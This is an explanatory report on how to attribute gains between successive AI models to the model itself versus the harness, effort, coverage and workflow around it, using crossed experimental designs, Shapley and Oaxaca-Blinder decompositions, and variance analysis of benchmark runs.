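# Separating model improvement from harness and effort when a new AI model outperforms its predecessor

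## What changes besides the model when a new model is compared with an old one?

Between February and April 2026, the number of Firefox security vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed after an AI search rose from 22 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to 271 with the newer Claude Mythos Preview, according to a Mozilla announcement quoted in Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the improvement in AI bug-finding over those months to both more capable models and much better techniques for running them.

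A cross-generation claim is a statement that a newer AI model is more capable than an older one by some amount. Developers make such claims with most releases, but by then the software around the model has usually improved, the budget has grown, and the people running it have learned from the previous attempt. To work out how much of the gain comes from the model, one first has to know what surrounds a model when it works.

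### From a language model to an agent

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to continue text. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. In comparisons between generations, "model" means this network with its weights fixed. The network processes text as tokens, whole numbers that stand for short pieces of text, and companies charge for its use by the token. Willison notes in *How coding agents work* that a language model is stateless. It retains nothing between requests, so other software has to store the conversation and resend all of it each time.

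A model can write a command but cannot run it by itself. An agent is a model together with software that runs such commands and returns the results, repeatedly, until the task is finished. Engineers call this software a scaffold or a harness, interchangeably. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* compares the model to an engine, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect because people can also use a model with almost no harness, such as in a chat window.

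Suppose a user reports that a Python library for reading dates crashes when the date field is empty, and a programmer gives the report to a coding agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The harness first assembles a prompt, the text that the model receives. In Codex, the prompt holds general instructions, a list of the available tools (one runs shell commands, another updates a plan), a note on which folders the agent may write to, and the name of the current folder. The programmer's request comes last. So most of the initial prompt comes from the people who built the harness.

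The model then returns either a final message or a request for a tool call. For the date library, the first output might be a request to run the existing tests. Teaching slides from UT Austin divide a step like this among three layers of software. The model (Claude Fable 5 in their example) selects the step, the harness (Claude Code) checks it against the permission rules and passes it on, and the operating system runs the tests. The harness appends the result, say two failures and fourteen passes, to the conversation as text and sends everything back to the model. The next outputs may be requests to open the file where the crash occurs, then edit it, then run the tests again.

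Each round makes the prompt longer, and every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one request. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls on a single task and could fill the window. When the token count passes a set threshold, Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter list of items, a step called compaction. If the shorter version omits a detail, such as an error message from an hour earlier, the model has to do without it or find it again. Two harnesses that shorten the conversation differently can therefore give the same model different information about the same task.

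The loop ends when the model returns a message with no tool call, such as "I fixed the crash", or when the harness reaches a limit on steps, tokens or time. The fix still has to be checked. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding agents, takes reported problems from popular Python projects and grades each proposed fix by running the project's own tests. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that a fix passes only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others. The agent's closing message doesn't affect the grade. Anthropic also distinguishes the agent harness, which turns a model into an agent, from the evaluation harness, which hands out the tasks, records the runs and adds up the grades. "Harness" alone normally means the agent harness.

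### How to read a score

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for grading them. One attempt at one task is a trial, and the pass rate is the share of trials that succeed. If an older model solves 200 of 500 tasks and a newer one solves 250, the pass rate rises from 40% to 50%. This is an increase of ten percentage points, but the newer model also solves 25% more tasks, so a reader who sees only a percentage in an announcement should check which of the two it is.

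The number of attempts matters as much as the unit. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* trials is 1 − (1 − *p*)^k. Benchmark designers write this as pass@k. The chance that all *k* trials succeed is *p*^k. An agent with *p* at 75% has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three trials, but only about a 42% chance of succeeding in all three. Pass@k suits work where one good answer is enough and somebody can recognise it, such as a search for a proof, while the chance that all trials succeed suits a customer service desk, where every failure reaches a customer. Pass@1, the chance of success at the first try, is the usual figure for coding.

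Scores also vary by chance. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, but outputs vary even when it is set to zero, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments' AI institutes. One reason is how providers batch users' requests together. Rerunning the same model with the same harness and tasks will therefore often give a slightly different pass rate.

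Mozilla's 271 is a count of vulnerabilities found in Firefox. It can't be turned into a pass rate because nobody knows how many Firefox contains, and it can grow just because people looked in more places.

### Five sources of change

Between one generation and the next, any of five things may change.

| Source of change | What it covers | An everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network itself, with its weights fixed | A programmer picks a newer model from the menu of the same coding tool |
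| Harness | The software that supplies prompts, tools, context management and stopping rules | The coding tool updates itself and from then on runs the tests after every edit |
| Effort | The tokens, attempts, time, money and human labour that go into a task | The programmer turns the reasoning setting from medium to high |
| Coverage | The share of a codebase or problem set at which people point the system | A team that tried the tool on one folder runs it on the whole project |
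| Workflow | The human and automated steps around the runs: choosing targets, checking results, removing duplicates, sorting by urgency | A colleague starts to discard false alarms before the reports reach the maintainers |

Many current models generate text that works through a problem before they answer, and the reasoning setting in coding tools lets the user adjust how much of this text the model produces. More reasoning uses more tokens and often produces a better result from the same weights.

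The five are harder to separate in a product than on paper. Codex comes with instructions written for particular models, so a user who picks a new model from the menu also changes part of the prompt. Engineers also rebuild harnesses to suit a particular model. Anthropic, for example, found that compaction alone did not keep Claude Sonnet 4.5 working well on long tasks, so its engineers added full resets, in which the model starts again with an empty context and a written handover. A later model without that weakness may gain nothing from the resets, which would still use extra tokens and time.

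Harness and effort overlap too. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues count tools, memory, written guidance for particular kinds of work and calls to other models as parts of a harness. They also include procedures that generate several answers and keep the best or the most common one. A developer who adds such a procedure changes both the harness, because the rule for selecting an answer is software, and the effort, because the extra answers use more tokens.

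Two testers who record the same model name may also have tested different configurations. Providers sometimes store the weights at lower numerical precision to save money, or allow a shorter context, and the International Network warns that the same model can then perform materially differently from one provider to another.

Coverage and workflow matter most outside benchmarks. On a benchmark, every system normally attempts the same tasks and a program grades the results, so the model, harness and effort are the most likely explanations for a higher score. In open-ended work, all five factors can affect the result. Mozilla's staff, helped by automated signals, choose which files and functions the system should examine. Its pipeline then compares the findings with known bugs and passes them to engineers, who judge and fix them. A change at any of these steps can alter the final count even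 if the model stays the same.

### Three questions, one score

People use the same score to answer three different questions, and the five sources matter differently to each.

Model developers want to know how good the weights are because they must decide whether a new training method is worth repeating. Improvements to the harness obscure this, so developers want to hold the harness constant. Researchers who track AI progress often want to isolate the effect of the weights too.

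A company choosing a coding assistant needs to know how good the system is as shipped, because it will buy the model and harness together, run them on its own code and stop when the bill gets too high. It has little need to know which component is responsible for the performance, as long as the product includes all of them. For a leaderboard meant to predict ordinary use, Gundlach and colleagues recommend testing with the harness that people will deploy.

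Safety evaluators ask what a well-resourced user could achieve. A default setup may hide abilities that a determined person could bring out, and bringing them out is called elicitation. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI testing body, the AI Security Institute, describes how staff refine the prompts, add tools, generate several answers and select the best, or have several copies of a model criticise one another. They also consider who the user might be, since malicious actors differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires elicitation to match both the capabilities of likely misusers and the context in which the developer expects people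 to use the model.

The International Network advises evaluators to grade all outputs by the same standard, but it lets the prompts and settings depend on the goal of the test. Identical prompts help in a controlled comparison but mislead when the goal is to find the best that a model can do, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another.

So two models can have three different gaps, all correctly measured. In a hypothetical case, the newer model might lead by five percentage points when both run in the same plain harness, by fifteen when each runs in the product its developer sells, and by two when experts with a large budget get the most out of each. The headline "fifteen points better" would be true of the products but would overstate both the improvement in the weights and the increase in danger.

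Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, that readers treat the same score as a property of the model when they compare papers, as a sign of the field's progress when they follow a benchmark over time, and as a property of the agent when they decide what to deploy. They argue that only the last reading is well defined, because the model and harness produced the score jointly. Even that reading requires the buyer to run the same harness at a similar budget, which many buyers will not do.

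### What a wrong attribution costs

The five sources of gains do not all continue in the same way, so a forecast that extends a line through past scores may be wrong. A better harness may also raise the old model's score, in which case its contribution is not evidence of what the next training run will bring. Extra effort has to be repeated on every task. Gains from coverage end once a team has scanned every file. The test budget can also distort the trend. The AI Security Institute reports that the usual caps on computing power in evaluations affect how fast the most advanced models appear to improve.

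Buyers lose more directly. A firm may pay extra for a new model because of a score that depended heavily on the developer's own harness, then run the model in its existing harness and see little of the gain. Or it may replace a model that would have done nearly as well after a software update. Zhang and colleagues argue that misattributed scores also influence which models get funding and which lines of research grow.

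Evaluators who test a new model in a poor harness may underestimate its risks and approve a release they would otherwise have delayed. If they instead credit the new model with a gain that came from a new harness, they have no reason to reassess the old model's safety, even though anyone who runs the old model in that harness might get much the same result. If the old model's weights have been published, the developer can no longer withdraw them.

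## Can a gain be divided between the model and everything else?

Suppose that a coding agent solved 40% of the tasks on a benchmark last year and this year's version solves 75%. The developer replaced both the model and the harness in between, but kept the tasks, the budget and the grading the same. To see what each change was worth, the developer also tests the two mixed configurations. With invented scores, the result might be:

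| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 52% |
| New model | 55% | 75% |

Experimenters call this a crossed design, because every model runs in every harness. The total gain is 35 percentage points. If the developer swaps the model first, the score rises from 40% to 55%, so 15 points are attributed to the model and 20 to the harness. If the developer swaps the harness first, the score rises from 40% to 52%, so 12 points are attributed to the harness and 23 to the model. Both calculations are correct, even though they divide the gain differently.

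The actual order of release doesn't determine how to divide the gain between the model and the harness. Customers who received the harness in March and the model in June would have seen the model add 23 points, but only because they already had the harness.

### Interaction

The two answers differ because the new model gains 15 points in the old harness and 23 in the new one. The 8-point difference is the interaction, the part of the gain that appears only when the developer makes both changes (75 − 55 − 52 + 40 = 8). Comparing the harnesses gives the same difference, since the new harness adds 12 points to the old model's score and 20 to the new model's.

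An interaction like this could arise if the new harness ran the tests after every edit and only the new model was good at working out why a test failed. Interactions can also be negative. For example, the context resets that Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would add less to a newer model that can manage without them.

Economists have dealt with the same problem for decades. Biewen (2013), in *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects*, gives an extreme case from East Germany. After reunification in 1990, unemployment rose sharply, and the income gap between people with and without jobs widened. Adding the higher unemployment to the near-socialist incomes of 1990 barely changes the income distribution, but adding it to the incomes of a few years later changes it enormously. Biewen also proves that the order of adding the changes makes no difference to their shares if, and only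 if, all the interactions are zero.

### The Shapley split

A common compromise is to average each change's contribution over the two orders. The model then gets (15 + 23) / 2 = 19 points and the harness gets (12 + 20) / 2 = 16. This is the simplest case of the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game. Giving each change what it achieves alone, 15 or 12, plus half of the interaction of 8 produces the same numbers.

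The Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks decomposition splits the joint effect of two factors equally between them. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) lists four requirements that only this method meets. The shares must add up to the total, they must not depend on the order in which the factors are considered, a factor that never changes the outcome must get nothing, and if outcomes are added together or rescaled, the shares must add or rescale in the same way. In one of the paper's worked examples, a variable that has no effect unless a second variable is present still receives half of their joint effect. Likewise, a harness feature that is useless to the old model would get half the credit for any effect it has with the new one.

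So the equal split follows from requiring symmetry, which no test run can confirm or refute. A developer might instead credit the model with most of the 8 points because it cost far more to produce, and the four scores would fit that convention just as well.

Biewen points out another drawback, which is that the split depends on how finely one lists the causes. Suppose the harness upgrade is a new search tool and a new set of instructions, and neither does anything without the other. If the developer counts them as two separate factors, there are six possible orders instead of two. In four of them, the model comes first or second, before the harness upgrade is complete, and adds 15 points. In the other two, it comes last and adds 23. The model's average contribution falls from 19 points to about 17.7, although no score has changed. Treating the tool and the instructions as one factor restores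 the 19, but someone has to decide which factors to group.

The number of test runs grows quickly with the number of factors. Five factors, each with an old and a new version, make 32 configurations and 120 orders in which the changes could be introduced. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) reports results for all 32 combinations of five harness components around a small model. On HotpotQA, a test of question answering, access to tools had a share of about +18 percentage points. A planning component had a share of about −3, with a 95% confidence interval entirely below zero, so on average it made the agent worse. On 100 mathematics problems from another benchmark, the agent solved 43% with three of the components and 24% with all five.

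### Shares of variance

Studies with several models and harnesses often report a different kind of share. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tests five models in five harnesses on medical tasks and splits each score into an overall mean, a model effect, a harness effect, an interaction and a deviation for the individual run. Applied to the invented table, this breakdown gives an overall mean of 55.5%. The new model averages 65% across the two harnesses and the old one 46%, a gap of 19 points, which is the same as the Shapley share.

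Wang and colleagues then square the effects to obtain shares of the variance, which makes small effects look much smaller. In the invented table, the model accounts for 57% of the variance, the harness for 40% and the interaction for only 2.5%. Yet the interaction contributes 8 of the 35 points, nearly a quarter of the gain. A reader who sees the 2.5% could easily conclude, wrongly in this case, that the order of the swaps hardly matters.

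In their own data, the harness and its interaction with the model together make up about a quarter of the variance, but the interaction could equally be counted with the model. These shares also depend on which models and harnesses the researchers included. The harness's share will be large if five models of nearly equal ability are tested in five very different harnesses, and small if the models differ widely and the harnesses are similar. This may be one reason why Gundlach and colleagues, who used different models, tasks and harnesses, found that the harness explained more of the variation than the model did.

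Gundlach and colleagues also found that entering models or harnesses into their statistical analysis first made little difference to the results. This means that the choice of model and the choice of harness were only weakly associated in their data. That is reassuring about their variance shares, but it is not evidence against interactions. Even in a complete crossed design, where every model runs in every harness and the two choices are unrelated, the model's gain can be 15 points in one harness and 23 in another.

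### The same scores on another scale

A rise from 50% to 55% and a rise from 94% to 99% are both five percentage points, but the second removes most of the remaining failures. Many researchers therefore convert scores to logits. The logit of a pass rate *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of the odds of success. Gundlach and colleagues use logits because an extra point near the top of a benchmark often reflects a larger gain in ability than an extra point in the middle.

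| Configuration | Pass rate | Odds of success | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old harness | 40% | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| Old model, new harness | 52% | 1.08 | 0.08 |
| New model, old harness | 55% | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| New model, new harness | 75% | 3.00 | 1.10 |

In logits, the total gain is about 1.50. The model adds 0.61 if the developer swaps it before the harness and 1.02 if after, so the interaction is about 0.41. The new model multiplies the odds of success by 1.8 in the old harness and by 2.8 in the new one. The Shapley split gives the model 0.81 and the harness 0.69. The model's share is 54% of the gain on both scales, but the interaction rises from 23% of the gain in points to 27% in logits.

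The change is modest because these scores lie near the middle of the scale. Closer to the top, switching from points to logits can even reverse the sign of the interaction. For example, an old system might score 80%, rising to 88% with a new harness alone, 90% with a new model alone and 95% with both. The interaction is 95 − 90 − 88 + 80 = −3 in points, so the two improvements seem to weaken each other, but it is about +0.14 in logits, where they seem to reinforce each other.

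Either scale can be appropriate, depending on the purpose. A company that pays for finished tasks will care about points, while a researcher comparing gains at different levels of difficulty may prefer logits. Some interactions remain whichever scale is used. If a harness raises one model's score and lowers another's, no rescaling that keeps higher scores higher can make the effects equal. Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern on GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, where the same change of harness raised some models' scores and lowered others'.

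### When only two of the four scores exist

Most announcements include only two of the table's four cells, the old system and the new system. Zhang and colleagues observe that publications usually report the model beside the score and leave out the harness, so readers may not notice that the other two cells exist. Mozilla's two Firefox counts are also a comparison of this kind.

If only the 40% and the 75% are known, the missing scores could be almost anything. Each row below fits the announcement equally well.

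| Old model, new harness | New model, old harness | Interaction | Model's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 75% | 0 | 35 points |
| 75% | 40% | 0 | 0 points |
| 40% | 40% | +35 | 17.5 points |
| 75% | 75% | −35 | 17.5 points |

Even assuming that neither upgrade ever does harm, the model's share can be anywhere from zero to the whole gain, which statisticians call being unidentified. More tasks or attempts would make the 40% and 75% estimates more precise but would not narrow this range.

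A Shapley share also conceals how the two upgrades interact, which is Biewen's main complaint about the method. The model gets 17.5 points in each of the last two rows, although the upgrades interact differently. When both mixed configurations score 40%, neither upgrade works without the other, so a customer who buys only one has wasted the money. When both score 75%, either upgrade is enough, and a customer who has one didn't need to buy the other.

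If the developer runs the old model in the new harness and it scores 52%, then the new harness adds 12 points for the old model, and switching to the new model in that harness adds another 23. The interaction between model and harness remains unknown until somebody also runs the new model in the old harness. Because the interaction is calculated from four scores, each with its own chance variation, it is harder to measure precisely than any single score.

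### How economists divide a difference

In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for dividing the difference between two populations' death rates into a part due to their age makeup and a part due to different death rates among people of the same age. In 1973 Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca separately used regression to divide a wage gap into a part due to differences in characteristics such as education and a part due to differences in what employers pay for them. Some researchers now speak of the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023), in *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*, object to the joint name because Kitagawa's method is a special case of Oaxaca-Blinder, for yes-or-no outcomes and people sorted into categories.

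Kitagawa's version accounts for a change in the mix of tasks, which the two-by-two table leaves out. Suppose an old system solves 60% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and half of its test is easy. Its score is 40%. A new system solves 70% and 30%, but 80% of its test is easy, so its score is 62%. Of the 22-point gain, 10 points come from higher success rates and 12 from the easier test. Kitagawa's formula gets the 10 by weighting the change in each success rate by the average of the two mixes, and the 12 by weighting the change in the mix by the average success rates. It needs only each system's success rate and share of tasks in each category, which a developer could publish without releasing the tasks.

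For two factors, these simple averages are the same as the Shapley split. Economists can also keep the interaction as a separate third part, but *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models* (Jann, 2008) shows that this version has its own ambiguity. Measured from the old system, the gain in the invented table is 15 for the model, 12 for the harness and 8 for the interaction. Measured from the new system, it is 23 for the model and 20 for the harness, minus 8 for the interaction. The size of the interaction is the same in both cases, but its sign depends on the starting point.

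Jann also warns that when measured characteristics cannot explain part of a wage gap, people often read that part as discrimination, although it contains the effect of everything the researchers did not measure. The same problem arises when a developer subtracts a known harness effect and credits the rest of the gain to the model, because the rest includes the effect of any unrecorded change in the budget, task selection or checking.

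AI testers have a large advantage over economists here, because a developer who still has the old model can run it in the new harness. Economists can't send a group of women back through their careers at men's rates of pay, so they have to use a regression, with its assumptions, to estimate what the women would have earned.

### Converting gains into training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares improvements across benchmarks by converting each improvement into training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The conversion is needed because a ten-point gain can mean very different things on different benchmarks. An improvement's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same result without it.

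The calculation starts by measuring the scores of two models trained with the same compute *C*, one without the improvement and one with it. The next step is to estimate *C*′, the compute that would reach the higher score without the improvement. The gain is *C*′ / *C*.

Davidson and colleagues estimated how much extra training compute would match the gain from LATS, a harness in which the model explores several partial solutions as branches of a tree. On a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting. They estimated that GPT-4 had taken about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase. But LATS also used about 80 times as much computation on each problem. The figure therefore combines the effects of harness and effort, and a buyer can't tell from it whether the tree search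 or the extra computation produced the gain.

Order also matters when gains are measured in equivalent training compute. Suppose the new model in the invented table is the old one with ten times the training compute, and scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. In the old harness, a tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points. The new harness adds 12 points to the old model, equivalent to about 6 times the compute, and 20 points to the new model, equivalent to about 22 times. Davidson and colleagues note that one could equally measure how much compute an improvement saves at an unchanged score, which can give a different number. Here, a model in the new harness could reach the new model's original 55% with about 7 times less compute, rather than 22.

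They also acknowledged that they took the scores from published papers and ran no experiments of their own. They suspected that combining several improvements on the same task would yield less than the product of their separate gains, but had too little data to check. The measure was also inappropriate, in their view, for comparing an agent with a bare model, because a bare model of any size cannot browse the web or run code. They thought comparing two agent harnesses would make more sense, but there was little data for it in 2023.

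Later work has mostly applied the measure to changes in the models themselves. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) put the gain from the transformer, the network design behind current language models, at 7.2 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that GPT-4o would have needed around ten times as much training compute to match o1, an early reasoning model, on three science and mathematics tests. As with LATS, part of that gain comes from the extra tokens o1 uses on each question.

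*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) replaces the single multiplier with a function of compute, because an improvement may be worth more in large training runs than in small ones. According to Forethought's summary, *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the gain from switching from the LSTM, an earlier design, to the transformer was about 6 times at 10^15 operations and 28 times at 10^17, and an extrapolation to the scale of 2017 gives about 91 times. The design and the amount of compute interact, so the earlier figure of 7.2 is hard to interpret without knowing the scale. A multiplier for a harness would likewise need a separate value for each model.

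### Is it meaningful to divide a joint effect?

One could object that the question behind this arithmetic has no answer. If a farmer makes a field both longer and wider, the new corner exists only because of both changes, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of it the extra length produced. Biewen, who uses a similar picture, finds it hard to see why any of the joint part should be assigned to either factor.

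The objection is right about the level of a score. On an agent benchmark, neither the model nor the harness scores anything without the other, so the question of how much of the 75% is due to the model has no useful answer. An equal split would give each 37.5 points regardless of the quality of either. A change from one system to another is easier to divide because there is a starting point. In the example, 27 of the 35 points come from changes that work on their own, and only the remaining 8 require the changes to be combined.

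Biewen's remedy is to report the effect of each change alone and list the interaction separately. In his study of the rise in German income inequality between 1999/2000 and 2005/2006, changes in what the labour market paid for people's characteristics explain about 35% of the rise by themselves, and tax changes about 25%, but together they explain only 48%. The tax cuts mattered less once the labour market had moved more people into incomes too low to be taxed. The labour market's share ranges from 22% to 35%, depending on the order in which the changes are introduced. The Shapley figure is 29%, which doesn't show the overlap that a government planning a tax reform would want to know about.

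The same reasoning applies to the invented table. Anyone with access to the old model and the new harness can check whether they would score 52% together. No single test would show that the model contributed 19 points. Customers who keep the old harness gain 15 points from the new model, and those who already have the new harness gain 23. The 19 is the average of these two gains, weighted equally.

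A single comparison is enough for most decisions. A firm that cannot change its harness should look at the 15-point gain. A firm that could update its software and keep the cheaper old model should compare 52% with 75%. A safety evaluator who wants to know whether an already released model has become more dangerous needs only the rise from 40% to 52%.

Shares are still useful when the interaction is close to zero, because every order then gives nearly the same division. This is more likely for small updates than for a full generational jump because, as Biewen points out, interactions shrink faster than the changes that produce them. Shares are also useful when people have to divide the credit, for instance to split a research budget between two teams. The Shapley split is a reasonable rule for that, provided they don't use it as a forecast.

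A counterfactual also has to specify what changes and what stays fixed. The old model may fail in the new harness because it has a shorter context window or never learned the harness's tool-call format. The 52% would still be the correct result of swapping only the model. If engineers rewrite the prompts to suit the old model, its score may well go up, but they will be measuring it in a third harness.

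## What experiment can separate the model from the harness?

A developer has to run the old model in the new harness and the new model in the old harness to fill in the two missing cells of a crossed table of models and harnesses. Everything else has to stay the same, which is the hardest part because the machines, the grading or the model behind a provider's name can change between runs. Scores also move by a few points even when nothing changes.

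*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) documents one such experiment in detail, including its mistakes. Arjmandi, of the German company evolutionID, tested whether coding models solve more tasks in their own developer's harness than in a neutral one that works with several companies' models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each ran in their developer's harness and in a neutral harness called deepagents. All four configurations attempted the same 80 programming tasks twice. Two cheaper models also ran in deepagents, once per task. Of the 800 planned runs, 792 received a grade.

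### Choosing the quantity to estimate

Arjmandi's experiment estimates how much the average pass rate changes when a model moves from one harness to another. To test whether a new model outperforms its predecessor, a developer would hold the harness fixed and swap the model, but the result would apply only to that harness. To claim that the new model is better in any reasonable harness, the developer has to test both models in several.

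Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, work out what this broader claim requires. They define the reliability of a ranking of models as the share of the relevant variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the models. With *t* tasks and *h* harnesses, it is

*M* / (*M* + *MT*/*t* + *MH*/*h* + *E*/(*t* × *h*))

where *M* is the variance between models, *MT* the variance that arises because some models suit some tasks, *MH* the variance that arises because some models suit some harnesses, and *E* everything else, including chance. Adding tasks shrinks the terms that contain *t* but does nothing to *MH*/*h*.

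Across nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues found reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of fixed model-harness pairs, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the models themselves. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. The estimates of *MH* are rough because each benchmark had just two or three harnesses. Still, the formula implies that a team with a large task set and one harness should usually spend any additional money on a second harness if it wants to draw general conclusions about the model.

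### Crossing, pairing and pinning

Arjmandi's experiment can show how the harness affects each of two models, but not how much of the gain from one model generation to the next comes from the model and how much from the harness. The design is not fully crossed, because it tested neither developer's model in the other developer's harness and included no older model from either family.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of five factors, for a total of 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 432 configurations. The factors were how much information the agent received, how it handled its own reasoning, how firmly the prompt asked it to check its answer, how long it could run, and which of three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model it used. The agents had to find and operate specialist scientific models, for example to estimate the distance of galaxies from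 images. Extra time helped only when the agent had enough information or a capable enough model. An experimenter who varied only the time limit, using a small model with little information, would have concluded that time hardly matters.

In a paired comparison, both configurations attempt the same tasks, and the analysis uses the difference between their scores on each task. A very hard task lowers both scores equally, so it doesn't affect the difference. Infrastructure problems can leave some tasks without a result from both configurations. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when evaluating o3 and o4-mini. A fair comparison with another model would use only the problems that both attempted.

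Pinning means recording and fixing the exact versions of the model, the harness and the environment. Arjmandi gave each run a fresh virtual machine with the same copy of the code and the same prompt. But the machines for OpenAI's harness had 4 gigabytes of memory and the others had 8, so memory also differed in the GPT-5.5 comparison.

An experiment should preserve some of the differences between harnesses. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) set the same step limit and network access for three commercial and open-source harnesses, aligned the point at which two of them shorten the conversation for some models, and left most other settings as shipped. Forcing identical tools on all three would have made the comparison tidier, but it would have tested the harnesses in a form that nobody uses.

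### Fixing the scoring rule

According to Arjmandi's planning documents, a run that reached the time limit would count as a failure. In practice, the software stopped the agent after 20 minutes and graded whatever code it had written by then. Of the 81 graded runs that reached the limit, 22 had already produced a passing fix.

The rule for grading timeouts matters because the harnesses reached the time limit at very different rates. With Opus 4.8, 32 of 160 runs in deepagents reached it, against one in Anthropic's harness. Eleven of those 32 passed. As graded, deepagents solved 50.0% and Anthropic's harness 48.8%. If timeouts had counted as failures, deepagents would have dropped to about 43%, between five and six points behind. Either rule is defensible. Grading unfinished code suits a programmer who is content to use it, while counting timeouts as failures suits one who waits for the agent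 to finish. But the choice decides which harness scores higher, so the experimenter has to make it before seeing the scores.

A spending limit also stopped Arjmandi's main run partway through. The interim scores overstated the final results for all four main configurations by about five points, probably because slow runs were still missing.

The tests that grade the work need checking too. Arjmandi checked that every task's reference solution passed and its unmodified code failed, which exposed one defective solution. Public benchmarks have worse problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another benchmark of software repairs, are broken. A task that no agent can pass adds a failure to both sides of a paired comparison, which makes the difference look smaller.

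Repairing a benchmark can create a false gain if the old model's score comes from the version before the repair. Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line work, changed 28 tasks in version 2.1, after which agents solved several tasks that none had solved before. Since version 4.0, a change in the first digit of the version number means that users must rerun the agents, a change in the second means that they need only regrade the old runs, and a change in the third means that the old results still stand.

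### Repeating the runs

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores vary when the same configuration is rerun. It tested three models in two harnesses at two temperature settings, ten times each, on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Within a single configuration, the highest and lowest of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. The standard deviation was typically about 1.5 points, and setting the temperature to zero did not reduce it.

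Small differences between runs grow as an agent works. In one example, two runs at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens. The first run then planned to search for a particular class, searched a single file, and put its change in the wrong place. The second planned to check the source code, searched the whole folder, and solved the task.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, it takes about nine runs of each agent to detect a two-point difference reliably and 36 to detect a one-point difference. They used harnesses that never shorten the conversation, so the figures may differ for commercial products. The calculation also covers only whether two agents differ on these 500 tasks, not whether they would differ on another 500.

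*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates two sources of uncertainty by treating the tasks as a sample from a larger population of possible tasks, and each run as a sample of what the agent might do on that task. With *n* tasks and *k* runs of each, the squared standard error of the average score is roughly (*B* + *W*/*k*) / *n*, where *B* is the variance between tasks and *W* the variance between runs of the same task. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) points out that more runs per task reduce only the contribution of *W*.

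With a budget of 160 runs, attempting 160 tasks once gives a more precise average than attempting 80 tasks twice, if that many tasks are available. Some repetition is still necessary, because single runs cannot show how much of the variation is chance. In Wiedmann and colleagues' experiment, about 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts was between repeated runs of the same configuration. More extreme settings would have made that share smaller, but the experiment already included three model sizes and time limits from 5 to 20 minutes.

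Vasundra Srinivasan's *Deployment Decision Reliability* (2026) finds that the choice of agent alone explains under 3% of the variance in outcomes, while the combination of agent and task explains 7% to 23%, according to Liu and Han's summary. Agents therefore differ more in which tasks they solve than in how many. Averaging over tasks hides most of this difference, and changing the mix of tasks can change which agent leads.

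### Analysing the results by task

When two configurations have each attempted every task once, the tasks that both passed or both failed don't show which is better, so McNemar's test uses only the tasks that one passed and the other failed. If the configurations are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that passed.

In Arjmandi's Opus 4.8 comparison, Anthropic's harness alone passed in 17 pairs of runs and deepagents alone passed in 19. Fair coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven 87% of the time, so the result doesn't suggest that either harness is better. For GPT-5.5, the split was 11 to 9 in favour of OpenAI's harness.

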